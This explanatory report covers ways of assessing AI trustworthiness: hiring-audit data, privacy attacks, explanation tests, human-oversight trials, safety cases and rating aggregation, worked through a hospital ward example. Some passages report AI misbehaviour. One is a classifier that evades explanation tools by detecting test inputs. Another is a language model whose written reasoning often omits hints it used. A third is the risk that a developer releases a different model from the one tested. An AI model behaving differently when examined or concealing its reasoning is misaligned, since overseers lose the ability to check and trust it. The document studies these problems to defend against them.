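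Researchers have found little public evidence that employers comply with the law, and the lack of evidence is hard to interpret. For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law covers a tool only if its output is the only factor in the decision, outweighs every other factor, or can overrule the others, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

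Published audits may understate how often tools have impact ratios below 0.8, because employers can choose what to publish. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but one employer had taken down a report with ratios below that level before the study began. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed people in the audit industry, who thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Publishing a low ratio could help someone sue the employer for discrimination, and employers may consider the city's fine, at most $1,500 a day for a violation, cheaper than that risk.

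Gerchick and colleagues later gathered 116 audits, every one they could find up to November 2024. Of these audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8, though this figure isn't directly comparable with nine out of 386 because one audit can contain many ratios. They also found serious problems with the data. Employers may pool their data with other users of the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Where there are too few real applicants, the auditor may use test data, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator, so it could not have detected bias in the tool.

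Missing information did more damage. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* applicants are unknown, its true selection rate lies between

s/(a + x) and (s + x)/(a + x).

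If 50 applicants of unknown sex were added to the example of 40 women selected out of 100, and all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could be anything from 27% to 60%, depending on how many of the 50 were selected. With the men's rate fixed at 50%, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.53 to 1.2. Across the audits that reported how many applicants were unknown, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this kind of assumption, which the researchers accept is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%, which still leaves a lot of doubt about a figure meant to reassure job seekers.

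Much of this is legal. Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Enforcement has been weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. This may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a city agency with a new commissioner, more staff and an interest in algorithmic decisions, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

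Tougher enforcement would produce more audits, but not necessarily better ones. The impact ratio is easy to calculate, but employers decide whether the law applies, whose data to use and, in practice, whether to publish. A hospital can avoid most of these problems through its contract with the supplier. It should ask for the counts behind every percentage, including the number of patients whose group is unknown, and insist that the data come from its own wards.

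### Far fewer measures for the other properties

Fairness is the property that researchers have done most to measure. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) drew on 63 publications to find ways of scoring AI systems on the seven requirements of the EU's expert group. It found many metrics for fairness, a number for robustness and safety, only a handful for privacy and transparency, and none for human oversight, accountability, or social and environmental well-being.

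The imbalance is probably real, but the review's method exaggerates it. The main search terms included "fairness", "bias", "transparency" and "explainability", but not "privacy", "oversight" or "accountability". The review also uses "metric" mainly for something an assessor can calculate by interacting with the system. That excludes most evidence about oversight, such as how often nurses accept bad advice, because collecting it requires studying the people who use the system.

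In 2025, Oliveira and colleagues tried to fill the gaps with a matrix that sets readiness thresholds on six dimensions, and demonstrated it on COMPAS. A demonstration on one system can't show that the thresholds separate safe systems from harmful ones. Assessors have learned more from experiments on particular questions, such as whether clinicians accept wrong advice, than from new scoring schemes.

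### Privacy

A privacy review usually starts with a data-protection analysis. The hospital team traces each item of data from the bedside to the supplier's servers and asks why the software needs it, who can see it and when it is deleted. EU law requires this kind of assessment when using personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The team might discover that the software needs a patient's age but receives the full date of birth, or that the supplier's engineers can open any record while fixing a fault. Both problems are easy to fix. But the analysis covers where the data are supposed to go, so it can miss information that a trained model reveals about the people whose records it learned from.

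Testers can run a membership test to check whether an attacker could work out whose records a model was trained on. This may be possible because models often make more confident predictions about those records. If the supplier trained a model on the records of patients at an HIV clinic, for example, knowing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

Suppose testers take 1,000 records from the training data and 1,000 similar records from outside it, and try to tell them apart using the model's scores. They correctly identify 200 of the training records and wrongly pick out 10 of the others. Their overall accuracy is 59.5%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. But 95% of the records they pick out are from the training data, and the leak is serious for the 200 people correctly identified. Testers should therefore report how many people they can identify with few false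 positives, as well as the average accuracy. McCormack and Bendechache mention ML Privacy Meter, an existing tool that measures risks to training data.

Testers can also try to recover training text from a language model. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, and picked out 1,800 outputs that looked memorised. They confirmed that 604 were copied from the training data, including some that contained people's names and contact details. A developer can make such tests more informative by planting invented records in the training data and checking whether the model repeats them.

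If these attacks fail, a better one may still succeed. Differential privacy offers a guarantee against all of them. The developer adds carefully measured randomness during training, so that no single person's record can change the result much. Formally, a procedure M has ε-differential privacy if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible results,

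P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S).

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much anyone can learn about whether a person was in the data. Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain patient was included. After seeing the model, the attacker can be at most 52% sure if ε = 0.1, and at most 73% sure if ε = 1. If ε = 10, the limit is over 99.99%, so it guarantees almost no privacy. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more randomness, which usually makes the model less accurate. A hospital therefore can't judge how much privacy a "differentially private" product guarantees unless the supplier gives ε.

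The hospital can even test the supplier's figure. The definition implies that an attack can't identify members more than e^ε times as often as it wrongly accuses non-members. In the test above, those rates were 20% and 1%, a ratio of 20. If the supplier had claimed ε = 1, the ratio should have been at most about 2.7, so the claim would almost certainly be false. (Many practical methods use a slightly weaker definition with a second parameter, δ, but δ is normally far too small to explain a difference like that.)

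The team should also ask what counts as one record. If the guarantee covers a single admission, a patient with four admissions gets the weaker protection of 4ε. No value of ε protects the original records from someone who breaks into the database.

### Transparency

Documents are the easiest evidence of transparency to collect. McCormack and Bendechache describe one scheme for scoring them in five areas: intended use, development, ethical considerations, technical validation, and warnings about deployment. Such a scheme reveals gaps well, but a supplier can score well with documents that are complete but wrong. The assessor should therefore check a few important statements. If the supplier states in the manual that it trained the model on adults from twelve hospitals, the assessor can ask for the number of patients from each.

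Logs are easy to test. The team can choose twenty alarms from the silent evaluation and ask someone who wasn't involved to reconstruct each one, including the readings the software received, the version that was running and the threshold in force. If the log leaves out the version number, a full reconstruction will be impossible after the first update. The test lets the team find this problem before it has to investigate a death.

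Explanations need more suspicion because they can be plausible but wrong. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed to a particular score. Suppose the software gives a patient a risk of 62%, and the explanation attributes this mainly to fast breathing and a high level of lactate, a chemical that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. A doctor would find that plausible, but the explanation is faithful only if those readings drove the score.

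To test this, the team replaces the two readings with normal values and runs the software again. If the risk falls to 20%, the explanation passes. If it falls only to 60%, something else is responsible, perhaps that a worried doctor ordered the lactate test at three in the morning. The team should repeat this for many patients and compare the results with changes to readings that the explanation called unimportant. One weakness is that a patient with normal breathing and otherwise terrible readings may be unlike anyone in the training data, so the software may respond strangely. Taking the replacement values from real patients who are similar in other respects helps.

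Another way to test an explanation method is to damage the model on purpose and see whether the explanations change. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the learned parameters of image-recognition models. Some explanation methods still produced almost the same pictures as before, so those pictures couldn't have been describing what the models had learned.

A dishonest developer can also make explanations misleading. LIME and SHAP work by feeding a model many artificial variations of a case. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this by building a classifier that discriminated by race on real cases but switched to a harmless rule when it detected artificial ones. Race often did not appear in the resulting explanations. Language models' written explanations of their own answers can mislead even when the developer is honest. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic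 added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, used a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

McCormack and Bendechache found that researchers nevertheless often judge explanations by asking users whether they trust the system more. This rewards persuasive explanations, even false ones. If explanations make nurses trust the ward software more when it is wrong, they make it more dangerous.

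### Human oversight and accountability

The hospital's file may name the charge nurse as the software's supervisor. That shows someone has the job, but not that the nurse can spot a wrong score at the end of a night shift when seven in ten alarms have been false. The clinicians who accepted half of the wrong recommendations in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment would have looked like good supervisors in such a file.

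Explanations are supposed to help with this. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether they do, in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. They showed 457 hospital clinicians in the United States descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. The clinicians first saw cases without AI, then cases with predictions from an AI model. Some predictions came from a reasonable model and some from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations, which highlighted areas on the X-ray.

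| | Change in accuracy, from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Reasonable model | +2.9 points |
| Reasonable model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The biased model did much more harm than the reasonable one did good. Explanations barely helped, even though the highlighted areas could have shown a careful reader that the biased model was relying on the wrong areas. The difference of about two points between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. These were written cases in an online survey, and clinicians with a real patient might be more careful, or busier and less careful. Still, the result is a good reason not to count an on-screen explanation as a safeguard until someone has tested it with the people who will use it.

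The hospital can run a smaller version in its training rooms. It could give nurses simulated patients, half with the software and half without, and include some deteriorating patients whom the software misses. If nurses notice 70% of these patients when working alone but only 50% when the screen shows a low risk, the software is leading them to skip checks they would otherwise have made, and the review board needs to know that. The trial should also count how often nurses dismiss correct alarms, because a nurse who always ignores the software would avoid being misled but get no benefit from it.

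Accountability is harder to measure, but the team can test it with drills. It can submit a mock complaint from a patient's family to see whether anyone with authority responds, and it can time how long the night staff take to switch the software off. The second drill may show that the manager on call has the authority to switch it off but lacks the password, a problem the hospital can fix in an afternoon.

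## Building an argument from the evidence: assurance cases

The hospital team's folder now contains the detection rates for 10,000 past admissions, the comparison between groups, the hazard analysis, the clean trials of the alarm and the penetration testers' report. A board member could read all of it and still not know whether to release the software, because nothing in the folder connects the results to that decision. An 80% detection rate may be excellent if nurses keep making their usual rounds but dangerous if they stop. Two board members could reach opposite conclusions from the same results without finding out where they disagree.

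An assurance case makes the connection explicit, step by step. A safety case is an assurance case whose claim is about safety. Britain adopted safety cases after a government committee criticised prescriptive safety rules in the 1970s. According to Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, the committee thought such rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect. Operators of hazardous plant therefore had to explain for themselves why their risks were under control. Assurance cases can also cover other properties. Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir (2024), in *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems*, propose one that covers all seven of the EU expert group's requirements.

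### A small case for the ward software

The hospital team could build its case like this:

1. State the top claim, which is what the board has to accept or reject. With the software, nurses will notice at least as many deteriorating patients in time as they do now.
2. Give the context, so that everyone is judging the same thing. The claim covers one version of the software, one alarm threshold, and the general wards where nurses record vital signs often enough.
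3. Explain the reasoning. The software adds prompts to the nurses' existing rounds. It could still do harm by showing a reassuring score for a patient who is getting worse, or by drawing nurses away from other patients.
4. Break the top claim into sub-claims that follow from this reasoning. (a) The software flags at least 75% of deteriorating patients in time for a doctor to reach them. (b) It withholds the score when laboratory results are too old. (c) False alarms take up no more than 20 minutes of each nurse's shift.
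5. Attach evidence to each sub-claim. For (a), the software caught 400 of 500 patients in past records, and the confidence interval starts at 76.5%. For (b), the team disconnected the laboratory feed in repeated trials. For (c), it counted alarms in the silent evaluation and timed nurses in the training rooms.
6. List the assumptions, which the case relies on without proving. Here the main one is that nurses will keep making their usual rounds.

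Engineers often draw an assurance case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The diagram matters less than whether each step of the argument holds up to criticism.

A doctor might first question the evidence for (a). The old records give the time when a nurse took each blood sample, but results reach the ward up to two hours later. The software therefore received results earlier in the test than it could have on a real ward. The team can answer this objection by repeating the test using the times when results reached the ward. Suppose 30 of the 400 correct alarms now come too late. The detection rate drops to 74%, with an interval from about 70% to 78%, and the team can no longer support sub-claim (a).

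The night manager might accept all the evidence but reject the inference that twenty minutes a shift means no patient will be neglected. Three alarms could go off at once when only two nurses are on duty. The silent evaluation recorded the time of every alarm, so the team can compare the busiest moments with the staff rota and rehearse the worst of them. If nurses can't cope, the case needs another safeguard, such as a way to call for help from the next ward.

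A nurse might doubt the assumption about rounds, because people tend to check less when a machine is checking too. The training-room trial with simulated patients would give early evidence of whether this happens. After release, the hospital can count how often nurses take vital signs and suspend the software if the number falls below a limit chosen in advance.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

The University of York's method for machine-learning components starts building the safety case while developers are making the component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Each stage ends with an outline argument for the team to fill in, and the completed arguments together form the component's safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for a component that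 detects pedestrians for emergency braking, reports that the method produces 34 items of evidence.

The first stage, scoping, starts with the hazards of the whole system. The team works out what the component must do to control them, without yet mentioning any machine-learning measure. For the hospital, the requirement might be "prompt a check in time for treatment". The component may not have to perform as well if a human or another device can catch its mistakes, but the team must allow for people's tendency to defer to machines.

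Next, the team turns this into measurable requirements, always including performance and robustness. In the guidance's example, a car must correctly locate pedestrians at a crossing, and one resulting requirement is that the box the software draws around a person be no more than 10% too large in any dimension. A component could meet such a requirement and still be unsafe, so domain experts review the requirements or the team tries them in a simulator.

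In the third stage, the team specifies what data it needs and checks their relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. The guidance mentions a kidney-failure model from DeepMind whose training patients were 93.6% male. The data can rarely cover every case. Even 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction make 16,856 combinations, so the team has to identify the gaps and explain why they are tolerable. It also sets aside verification data, chosen to make the model fail, and hides them from the developers.

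Developers then train several candidate models, test them on separate internal data and log the reasons for their choices. In the fifth stage, verification, people sufficiently independent of the developers check every requirement at least once, by testing or by mathematical proof. The guidance is sensibly cautious about proofs, because a proof that a model still recognises one image after tiny changes to its pixels is weak evidence of how the model will perform in rain.

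The last stage is deployment. The team installs the model in the full system, tests it in realistic scenarios and shows that the system can tolerate the model's expected errors. One way to test it is a "shadow deployment", much like the hospital's silent evaluation. The system must also check that its key assumptions still hold. For example, a car whose pedestrian detector works only in daylight could measure the light and hand control back to the driver at dusk. If the system fails at any stage, the team may have to return to an earlier one.

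AMLAS allows unbalanced data, but the team has to explain why the data are good enough for this use, and a reviewer can dispute the explanation. With a checklist, the team might only have to answer yes when asked whether the data are balanced. A hurried team could still fill in the AMLAS outlines mechanically. The method also covers only the component, relies on an acceptable level of risk set elsewhere, and concentrates on models trained once on labelled examples. It therefore suits the ward software better than a chatbot.

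### UL 4600

UL 4600, from the US standards body Underwriters Laboratories, applies to a whole product, such as a car that drives without human supervision. The first edition came out in 2020 and the third in 2023. The standard gives criteria for judging a safety case, but developers can choose how to build one. Required topics include risk analysis, testing, maintenance and interactions with pedestrians.

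UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) gives long lists of prompts under these topics, but a company can't finish its case just by working through them. The standard describes the lists as non-exhaustive and the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", so design teams have to add whatever else matters for their vehicle.

The standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk either, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that whoever writes the case therefore has to define "safe", and that the definition concerns the total risk, not each risk separately. Ten independent hazards may each look acceptable if they cause harm once in 10,000 trips, but together they cause harm on about one trip in 1,000.

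UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when the case may no longer hold. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) found that published examples often leave out how an indicator contributes to safety. The hospital's count of vital-sign checks would be a good indicator because it tests a stated assumption.

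The assessment is less demanding than it sounds. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a principal contributor to the standard and last updated in 2021, explains that the assessor must be independent but can come from inside the company. The assessor mainly checks whether the case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team judge its technical substance. The company doesn't have to show the case to the public or any third party. Some companies publish material anyway. Uber's driverless-car unit released its safety case framework in 2019, and Waymo has described its own approach.

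### How confident to be in a case

A board that follows every step of an argument may still want to know how much to trust the conclusion. Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined twelve proposals for calculating this confidence. Five use Bayesian networks, in which an analyst enters probabilities for the evidence and for how each claim depends on it, and software computes the probability of the top claim. Six others divide each judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, or use closely related methods, to distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence against a claim. The last uses weighted averages.

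Graydon and Holloway found some empirical assessment for only two of the twelve techniques. They made small changes to the proposers' own examples where they could, and nine techniques produced implausible results. They concluded that nobody should recommend these calculations as part of the basis for releasing a critical system until researchers have validated them.

Averaging the team's confidence in each claim of the ward case can easily mislead. Suppose the team is 95% confident that the software detects enough patients, 95% confident that it withholds old scores, and only 10% confident that nurses will keep making their rounds. The average is 67%, which sounds tolerable, but the case holds only if all three claims are true. If they are independent, the probability of that is about 9%. Multiplying can also mislead, because a team could raise its score by leaving out steps. An argument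 with twenty independent steps at 95% each comes out at 36%.

An alternative is eliminative argumentation, developed by John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, in which the team lists reasons why its claims, inferences or evidence might be wrong and tries to rule out each one. The team might report that it has resolved seven of ten doubts, without treating this as a 70% probability that its main claim is true. However, a less thorough team could list only three doubts, resolve them all and appear to have done better. The count also gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one.

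Still, a list of doubts is more useful to the hospital than a confidence score, as long as reviewers can add to it and the board reads the entries. The board can learn what to find out next from an entry like "We don't know whether nurses will keep checking," but not from a score of 67%.

### Whether assurance cases improve decisions

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a completed safety case, which *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, called "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown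 for 30 years.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how the Nimrod safety case was approved. The crews and engineers at the aircraft's base took no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been closed off or properly mitigated. The paper also cites the Ladbroke Grove rail crash inquiry, where a former railway inspector testified that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

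These inquiries are strong evidence that a bad safety case can do harm by making people feel safe, but they are not evidence against good safety cases. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the Nimrod inquiry's finding that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, a reply to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, argues that Britain's offshore industry needed safety cases after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster because rules alone could never have kept up with the technology. But inquiries follow accidents, so they can't show how many accidents good safety cases have prevented.

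Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, call the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases weak, a notable admission since two of them also wrote AMLAS. The main study they found relied on interviews and earlier literature, and accounts of successful projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. A fair test would compare safety cases with other uses of the same money, such as stricter technical standards, but few companies would pay to assure one system twice. Habli and colleagues instead suggest tracking aircraft software that was assured in different ways and counting the safety events over five years. Their plausible but untested hypothesis is that explicit arguments help more with novel systems, such as aircraft that taxi themselves, than with familiar braking software.

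Leveson's best-known objection to safety cases is confirmation bias. People writing a safety case start with the conclusion that the system is safe and look for support, and they may never include evidence against it. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a case free of this bias.

An independent reviewer can supply the missing criticism only if they have the skill, time and authority to challenge the argument. The Nimrod safety case was accepted even though it had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. An assessor who only checked that every claim had a document attached would probably have accepted it too.

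Haddon-Cave recommended short "risk cases", written in-house with the people who operate the equipment, to shift attention from proving safety to managing risk. Sujan and colleagues (2016), who reviewed six British industries, similarly advise health services to use safety cases more to expose risks than to demonstrate acceptable safety. The ward's night nurses should therefore help write the case. The hospital could also pay someone outside the project to write the best argument against release, and give the board both documents.

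### Cases for advanced AI

Safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models became a research field in 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute has since published outline arguments. A typical one is that a model can't do something dangerous, such as help substantially with a new kind of cyberattack, because it failed tests of that ability. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and developers also publish risk reports on particular models.

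According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety engineers would find that argument thin. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests are only part of the case that it is safe. Many proposals for AI concentrate on release and include little about how developers trained the model or how their organisation handles warnings. Feakins and colleagues also found an outline that attached test evidence directly to the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattack, without arguing why the evidence was enough. They want developers to start the case before training and update it until the model is retired.

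The criticism is sound, but the comparison with engines is limited. Engineers understand fairly well how a thicker blade makes an engine safer, whereas AI developers often can't tell which training decision made a model behave well. They may have to rely on tests for now. If so, an argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability holds only until a model gains that ability. The developer then needs a different argument, based on safeguards or on the model's behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that writing safety cases makes people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

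Even a good argument is no use if the developer releases a different model from the one it tested. In *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, Tang (2026), a former digital minister of Taiwan, proposes a way for outsiders to check. Developers would publish a hash for each version they release. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. The developer would run the safety tests inside secure hardware that records the inputs and complete transcripts. It would also place an identical copy of the model in escrow and set in advance when the copy will be released, such as when public models are already at least as capable in every risky area. Once the copy is released, outsiders could confirm that its hash matches and repeat the tests. Until then, cryptographic proofs could show that the model behind the hash produced particular outputs,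 without revealing the model.

The scheme would answer one doubt about the evidence well, but it can't show that the developer chose good tests. A hash of the model alone also would not detect changes to the instructions, filters and tools around it. The hospital could use a simple version now by asking the supplier for hashes of the tested model and its settings, and comparing them with the installed files after every update.

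## Combining ratings on several properties into one result

A review may find a system strong on some properties and weak on others, but the board has to make one decision. Suppose the hospital team rates the ward software's residual risk on five properties, from 1 (low) to 4 (high). Privacy and security each get 1, and reliability and transparency each get 2. Fairness gets 3, because the software misses more deteriorating patients in group B than in group A. The board could discuss these ratings and vote, or it could adopt an aggregation rule, which turns the ratings into one result. Different rules would lead to different decisions about the same software.

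### Five rules for the same ratings

In these formulas, r₁ to rₙ are the ratings on n properties:

| Rule | Formula | Result for the ward software |
|---|---|---|
| Worst rating | max(r₁, …, rₙ) | 3 |
| Average | (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n | 9/5 = 1.8 |
| Weighted average | w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ, with weights that add up to 1 | 2.25, with half the weight on fairness and an eighth on each other property |
| Total less credit for safeguards | (r₁ + … + rₙ) − c | 9 − c |
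| Minimum standard for each property | rᵢ ≤ mᵢ for every property i | Depends on the limits mᵢ |

If the board approves only results of 2 or less, the software passes on the plain average but fails on the worst rating and the weighted average.

For a total, the limit becomes 10, the sum of five ratings of 2, so the software's total of 9 passes even without credit for safeguards. Credit would matter if reliability and transparency each rose to 3. The total would then be 11, but a 15% deduction, the rate in Canada's points system, would bring it down to 9.35. The board should also check that the credit doesn't count the same safeguards twice, since the ratings already measure residual risk.

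A high rating here means high risk, so a minimum standard sets the highest rating allowed. A board that allows no rating above 2 will reject the software. A board that allows 3 for fairness and 2 for everything else will approve it, but will have to explain to group B's patients why the limit for fairness is looser.

A serious weakness of the average is that good ratings can cancel out a terrible one. A system rated 4 on security and 1 on everything else averages 1.6, which is better than the ward software's 1.8, even though an intruder might be able to silence the system's alarms. A supplier can also dilute a bad rating by adding a property on which the system easily rates well. If the team added environmental effects with a rating of 1, the ward software's average would improve to 1.67, although the software had not changed.

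Using the worst rating as the overall result prevents both problems but ignores the other ratings. Both the ward software and a system rated 3 on all five properties get a 3, so a supplier who can't improve the worst rating gets no credit for improving the others.

### Scales and weights

Averaging also treats each step on the scale as equally large, but the team may only have meant that 3 is worse than 2. If a high risk is really much worse than a moderate one, it might be better to score the four levels as 1, 2, 5 and 10. The software's average is then 11/5, or 2.2, so it fails the limit of 2 even though the team's judgement of each property is the same. This matters because the ratings are often subjective. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, observe that companies' methods for assessing AI risk rely heavily on subjective judgement.

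The choice of weights is easier to examine. Reliability and transparency are rated exactly at the limit of 2, so their weights can't push the result over it. Fairness is one point above the limit, and privacy and security are each one point below, so the software fails whenever fairness has more weight than privacy and security combined. A board can discuss whether fairness should have that much weight without doing any arithmetic.

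If the team drew sets of weights at random, with every possible set equally likely, the software would pass in 75% of the draws. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) uses a related idea to give language models a single score that reflects the many things users value. On TrustLLM and DecodingTrust, two sets of tests that cover several properties, the method outperformed both plain averaging and Pareto optimality. Pareto optimality rules out a model only if another is at least as good on every property and better on at least one, so it can leave a buyer with many candidates. A single score helps a buyer choose between models. For a release decision, however, the 75% only shows how much the result depends on the weights, and patients in group B may have good reasons to prefer weights under which the software fails.

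### What twelve published frameworks do

In 2024, Anna Schmitz and colleagues compared how twelve assessment frameworks combine different kinds of risk. They searched an OECD database for places that were especially active in regulating AI, defined as having at least five relevant laws or policies. They also searched the websites of the EU institutions and earlier reviews. They included frameworks from governments, standards bodies, industry associations and AI institutes. They excluded company frameworks, purely academic proposals, and lists of principles or questions with no method for evaluating the answers.

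The researchers compared what each framework means by risk, whether the use affects how it combines risks, how far it puts numbers on them, and how much guidance it gives on combining them. Most frameworks treated risk as the chance of harm, and only NIST's also included positive effects. Half gave some guidance on assigning numbers, usually by attaching scores to verbal descriptions. One framework, for example, gives 1 point for "little to no impact" and 2 for "moderate".

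Far fewer had a formula for the overall result. The researchers found three kinds:

- The worst rating, used by the German Data Ethics Commission and by the Alan Turing Institute in its framework on human rights.
- The average, used in a German scheme called VCIO.
- Adding some scores and subtracting others, as in Canada's points system.

None of these formulas adjusted its weights to the system's intended use. The frameworks that did take intended use into account when balancing risks contained only general advice on how to do so. Assessors therefore had to choose between a precise rule that applied the same weights to every use and a flexible one that relied mostly on their judgement.

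Schmitz and colleagues doubt that one fixed formula could suit every use. A sticker may be enough to tell drivers that AI estimates the charging time at a public charger, but a doctor who uses AI to classify strokes needs detailed documentation of its limits. They recommend setting priorities separately for each field and letting assessors depart from them if they give reasons. The recommendation is sensible, though Schmitz also co-wrote one of the twelve frameworks, the Fraunhofer catalogue, which itself relies on reasoned judgement.

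Academic work had already proposed weights that vary with the use. *ComplAI* (2022) proposes an "AI Trust factor", a weighted sum of scores for qualities such as fairness, robustness and explainability. An organisation's own experts choose the weights, giving more to fairness and explainability for a model that predicts disease than for one that predicts which customers will leave. This makes the formula flexible, but it leaves the hardest choice, setting the weights, to people who may want the system approved.

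### Fixed grades and argued judgements

VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. The version in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) covers five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. For each indicator, such as whether the developer has documented where the data came from, the assessor picks the description that fits the product. Each description has a grade from A, worth 0 points, to G, worth 6.

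The assessor averages the indicator ratings under each criterion and rounds the result. With A counted as 0 and B as 1, an A and a B average 0.5, which rounds up to a B. Some indicators can override the average. If an indicator for a necessary condition gets a G, the criterion gets a G. If an indicator for a sufficient condition gets an A, the criterion gets an A. The assessor then averages the criteria under each value in the same way, but without overrides.

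Averaging the ratings can hide a complete failure on one criterion. Transparency has four criteria, and each is rated from A, which counts as 0, to G, which counts as 6. A product with a G for documenting its data sets and an A for the other three averages 1.5, which rounds to 2, so its label would show a C for transparency.

The scheme gives five separate grades, with no overall grade and no minimum for any value. A buyer can therefore see that one product is better on privacy and another on transparency. Hauschke and Hildebrandt intend the grades to describe a product independently of its risk, and leave companies and governments to set minimums. The ward software and a film recommender could both get a C, though a hospital should probably be more concerned about that grade.

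Under the Fraunhofer catalogue, the assessor first considers the system's intended use and rates the potential harm from a failure in each of six dimensions as low, medium or high. The assessor then drops any dimension rated low. Reliability can never be rated low, because a system whose errors didn't matter might as well produce random outputs. After examining the evidence, the assessor judges the remaining risk in each dimension as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable.

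If any risk is unacceptable, the assessor can't call the system trustworthy. If every risk is negligible, the system passes. In cases between these, the assessor has to show that the remaining risks are unavoidable because reducing them would conflict with another dimension, and justify the priority given to each. The ward software would probably fail here. If group B's patients do worse because nurses on one ward record vital signs less often, the hospital can reduce the gap without harming privacy or security, so the gap is avoidable. The software passed under the plain average because that method didn't require anyone to check whether the problem could be fixed.

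This method takes more work than VCIO's, and two assessors may reach different conclusions. But a reader can more easily challenge the claim that a gap is unavoidable than an average rating of 1.8. Waymo also weighs its release criteria qualitatively.

A newer German standard combines the two approaches. The OECD's catalogue entry *MISSION KI* describes it as a voluntary standard, from November 2025, for systems below the EU's high-risk threshold. The assessor first decides how much protection the use needs on each criterion, then grades the evidence from A to D. Where the need is high, only an A is enough. A system that falls short on any criterion fails. According to VDE's *MISSION KI*, an announcement from the German engineering association, the final report also shows how far the system meets the requirements.

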